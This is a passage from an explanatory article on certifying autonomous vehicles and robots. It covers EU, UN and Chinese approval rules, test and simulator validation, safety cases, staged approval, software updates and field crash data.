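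By the $3/n$ rule, supporting the footnote's figure would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. For most uses, the EU caps registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The first 1,500 vehicles, driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years to accumulate those hours. Makers therefore cannot demonstrate the figure by driving before approval and need other evidence.

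An approved vehicle may still need permission to operate, because member states keep the right to regulate driverless traffic on their roads.

### The UN, China and the United States

In June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The same requirements were added to two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

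Regulation No. 185, the regulation under the 1958 agreement, was not yet law after the vote. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Its entry into force won't automatically admit driverless vehicles to public roads, because each country issues its own approvals (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

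The UN rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This lets makers of very different systems choose suitable evidence, but two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. The FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

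China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It builds on the UN rules with more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human within their operating conditions, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). It also adds standardised test scenarios, according to Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). These should make results easier to compare, but makers can also tune their systems to a fixed set of scenarios. A separate draft traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the system is driving, according to Xiao.

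In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without a government approval step. Performance standards for automated driving are still being prepared. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the American representative said her country would publish the draft global rules for public comment. Sifakis, the critic of simulated mileage, told Xiao that because the United States relies on companies' own statistics, it has no clear rule for proving safety. He thinks China's compliance testing may slow development but will be an advantage in the long run.

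### Tests on track and road

The EU and UN rules draw on the same five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | EU regulation | UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Allowed if the maker validates the simulator, but cannot replace the required physical tests | Test tools must meet credibility criteria |
| Track | The authority conducts or witnesses a minimum list of tests | Part of the maker's validation |
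| Public road | Tests of road layouts, traffic rules and parking | Part of the maker's validation |
| Audit | Safety management certificate, valid for at most three years | Audited safety management over the whole life cycle |
| Service | Prompt notice of serious crashes, and a yearly report | Continuous monitoring and reporting |

The EU's minimum list of tests includes a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and a fallen traffic sign. The car also must not brake hard for a harmless object such as a small branch. The authority picks the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder to prepare for the exact test.

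The regulation does not specify how many times to repeat each test. By the zero-failure formula, one run without a failure rules out only failure probabilities above 95%. These tests can expose a false description of the system, but they can't support a claim that its failure rate is low.

Some of the pass criteria are exact. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

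$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ the strongest braking, $\rho$ the delay before braking starts and $\tau$ the time it takes to build up. For a car with belted passengers, the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 m. If the other car cuts in closer than that, a collision does not automatically count as a failure.

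The requirement applies "independently of environmental conditions". On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 3.03 seconds at the same closing speed. Driving more slowly doesn't solve this, because at any closing speed, braking this weakly takes more time than the formula allows. The maker would have to exclude such roads, rely on steering, or justify different values to the authority.

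The maker must show to the authority's satisfaction that the vehicle is "safely controlled" in untested conditions within the operational design domain. The regulation prescribes no method, so a maker could offer a sensitivity limit, a reweighted failure rate or a bound on perception error, and the authority would have to judge the assumptions behind it.

The 2026 amendment on automated parking largely lets the manufacturer decide the smallest road user included in several tests. The amendment calls this the "smallest relevant object" and defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the manufacturer specified a standing child one metre tall, those tests would not include a crawling toddler. The system must still avoid all collisions with road users, and the authority can demand extra tests, but it would first have to notice that the toddler was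 missing.

### Validating the simulator

Under the EU rules, a maker that uses simulation must document its reliability in a "simulation handbook". The work has three main parts:

1. Verification: check the program for errors, estimate the numerical error and find out which inputs affect the results most.
2. Validation: compare simulated and physical results, for instance detection rates, positions over time or the moment when braking starts.
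3. Uncertainty: estimate the errors in the inputs, parameters and structure of the model, calculate their effect on the results and add safety margins where necessary.

The maker can validate the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the surroundings separately or together. Separate checks help expose errors that cancel out in the combined result. The maker also proposes the measures of agreement and the tolerance, so the authority should check that the maker doesn't rely on correlation alone, which doesn't reveal constant errors.

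Regulators also require the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. Paired trials alone can't show this. For example, trials on dry roads can't establish that the simulator is accurate on ice. The maker needs either measurements on ice or a physical reason to expect the simulator to remain accurate there.

### How a safety case connects a test to a use

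A safety case makes such reasons explicit. For the delivery robot, the top claim might be that one software release is acceptably safe for deliveries on one ward. It could rest on three supporting claims:

1. In the hall's mix of conditions, the robot fails in at most 0.1% of crossings. The evidence is the 3,000 clean trials and the checks on the reference cameras.
2. The ward has the same mix of crossings, and the robot perceives and brakes there as it did in the hall. The evidence is a survey of the ward and measurements on its floor.
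3. If conditions change, the robot detects this and stops safely. The evidence is staged tests of the monitor and the fallback.

The second claim includes the assumption that the trials represent the ward, and running more trials in the hall cannot support that assumption. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%.

AMLAS, published in 2021 by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, is a method for building this kind of argument for a machine-learning component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers address representativeness at the data stage, where they must justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A data set of walking volunteers, for example, may be perfectly labelled but incomplete because it includes no wheelchair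 users. A good verification result on such data would leave the same gap in the argument about the ward. At the deployment stage, developers test the component within the full system and check the assumptions made earlier.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, applies to the whole product. It requires a safety case and lists topics that the maker must address, but sets no pass mark for road performance. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements taken in service that can show a claim is false. For the robot, one indicator could be the share of crossings with three people. If that share rose from 10% to 60%, the limit of 0.1% would no longer hold, even if the robot had not yet failed.

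A safety case is weakened by the fact that its maker writes it and has a strong incentive to find it convincing. EU authorities use sampling to check whether the argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the maker has implemented it. A logical argument can still rest on a false premise about the ward, so assessors need to look for evidence both for and against each premise.

### Why testing alone gives little confidence

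Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot give high confidence in a critical system, however many miles or hours the tests cover. They say engineers also need to understand why the system works before they can trust it in situations the tests left out.

A standard formula from software reliability shows how much such understanding can add. Let $q$ be the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all, and $p$ its failure probability per run if it does have one. The chance of completing $n$ independent runs without a failure is

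$$q + (1-q)(1-p)^n.$$

A robot that exactly met the 0.1% limit would fail about 73 times in a year of 200 crossings a day, and would have practically no chance of a year without a failure. If engineers could justify $q$ = 90%, the chance of a year without a failure would be at least 90%, however large $p$ was.

Analysis of the design can support a high $q$ for a simple braking program, but nobody can credibly claim one for a large perception network, which is known to make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust learned components as little as possible and to guard them with simpler ones, though a guard for a car usually needs learned perception too.

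The argument is strongest where society demands extremely low failure rates, as in aviation. A driverless taxi only has to be at least as safe as a manually driven car, and a large fleet can eventually provide direct evidence of whether it is.

Aviation regulators have moved more cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers must show that their data cover the operational design domain and that the trained model performs well on new data. The model must stop learning before it enters service. The paper is guidance and does not provide a route to approving a pilotless airliner.

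### Approval in stages

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Georgios Bakirtzis, Ufuk Topcu and colleagues (2022) propose replacing a single approval with a list of approved uses, each tied to a specific context. Regulators would add or remove entries throughout the system's life as evidence arrives. The hospital might first allow the robot to carry linen at night on one ward, then parcels by day, and withdraw the daytime permission if near misses increased.

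A staged approach suits black-box systems because each stage measures behaviour in the place where the next decision applies, but the hospital must still extrapolate from one stage to the next. A good record with linen at night is little evidence of safe behaviour during visiting hours, so the hospital would still need either a reason to expect safe behaviour then or close supervision at the start.

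The EU's limit of 1,500 registrations restricts exposure, but it isn't dynamic certification because a good safety record does not raise the limit. The Commission decided to lift the limit first for automated parking, citing available technology and new UN rules on steering and braking. It also added technical requirements for that use.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, objects to gaining confidence in a system's safety by exposing the public to early versions. Pedestrians can't avoid driverless taxis by declining to ride in them. The people who bear the early risk also may not be the ones who later benefit from a safer version.

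A supervised first stage reduces this problem. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of the ward's crossings rather than 0.1%, and an attendant stops nine out of ten failures before they reach a person. Over 3,000 crossings, the robot would fail about 30 times, and about three of those failures would reach a person. If the hospital ended the trial at the first failure, whether or not the attendant stopped it, the trial would last about 100 crossings on average, with a 10% chance that the failure had reached someone.

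Such a rule works for frequent failures. A fatal fault that occurs once in a million crossings would almost certainly not appear until after the first stage, when the robot was in many hospitals. Koopman's objection still applies to faults like that, and the maker needs other evidence before the first stage begins.

### When an update needs new evidence

EU-approved vehicles carry a software identification number, and the manufacturer must change a unit's software identification when an update alters a function that the regulation covers. UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates also requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, they must return to the approval authority before releasing it. Changes to sensors or their positions also need further assessment.

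This works well when engineers can trace the effects of a change. For example, a new menu on the passenger screen needs no braking tests, but a change to the braking delay requires new stopping measurements and a new calculation of safe distances. Permission to drive in snow requires evidence gathered in snow, even if the software stays the same.

Retraining a perception network is harder to classify. Suppose the robot's makers add 10,000 images of wheelchairs to the training data. Training can alter weights that the network also uses to detect people on foot, so testing only wheelchair detection would miss a new weakness elsewhere. The makers should therefore also replay the old recordings and run some new trials.

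Frequent updates also split the field record across software versions. A fleet that gets new software every month never collects 30 million hours on one version. The maker can count hours from older versions only with evidence that the new version is no worse. EU vehicles must record the software version with every logged event, so investigators can at least match each crash to the right version.

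### What field data add

In the EU, manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay. They have a month to report that a vehicle drove outside its operational design domain or failed to reach a safe stop when necessary. Each year, they must also report whether performance in service is consistent with the assessment made before approval. This reporting provides the first evidence in the process that comes from actual deployment conditions.

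The largest body of such evidence concerns Waymo's driverless taxis. A 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American car insurers, reportedly found that they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Laboratory results cannot replace this evidence, because it covers real pedestrians, worn sensors and situations that no test engineer listed.

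The comparison depends on matching the human drivers to the same streets and times of day. Taxis that avoided snow or fast roads would look safer compared with a citywide average, even if they drove no better. Human drivers also leave some crashes unreported, which would make the taxis' advantage look smaller than it is.

An average can also hide much weaker results on some streets. Assuming that human drivers crash equally often per mile on all streets, the taxis would have 68% fewer crashes overall if they had 75% fewer on nine tenths of their miles and only 5% fewer on the rest. A city considering the service would need to know which of these two groups its own streets resemble.

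Crash counts also give much less information about deaths than about crashes overall. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes and one death over the distance the fleet drove, and the fleet had 32 crashes and no deaths. With 95% confidence, the reduction in crashes is between about 55% and 78%, but the fleet's death rate could still be up to three times the human rate.

Driverless vehicles can cause harm without crashing. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle safety regulator, warned about driverless vehicles obstructing emergency responders. A driverless taxi that stops in front of a fire engine may delay a rescue, but it would not add to the count of police-reportable crashes.

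The EU rules require automated vehicles to respond properly to emergency vehicles and their crews, and the physical tests must confirm that a vehicle doesn't block traffic with too many safety stops. However, the minimum list of tests doesn't include one with an approaching ambulance or fire engine. An authority can add such a test, and reports from fire crews would help it decide where the automated vehicle should be in that test when the siren starts.
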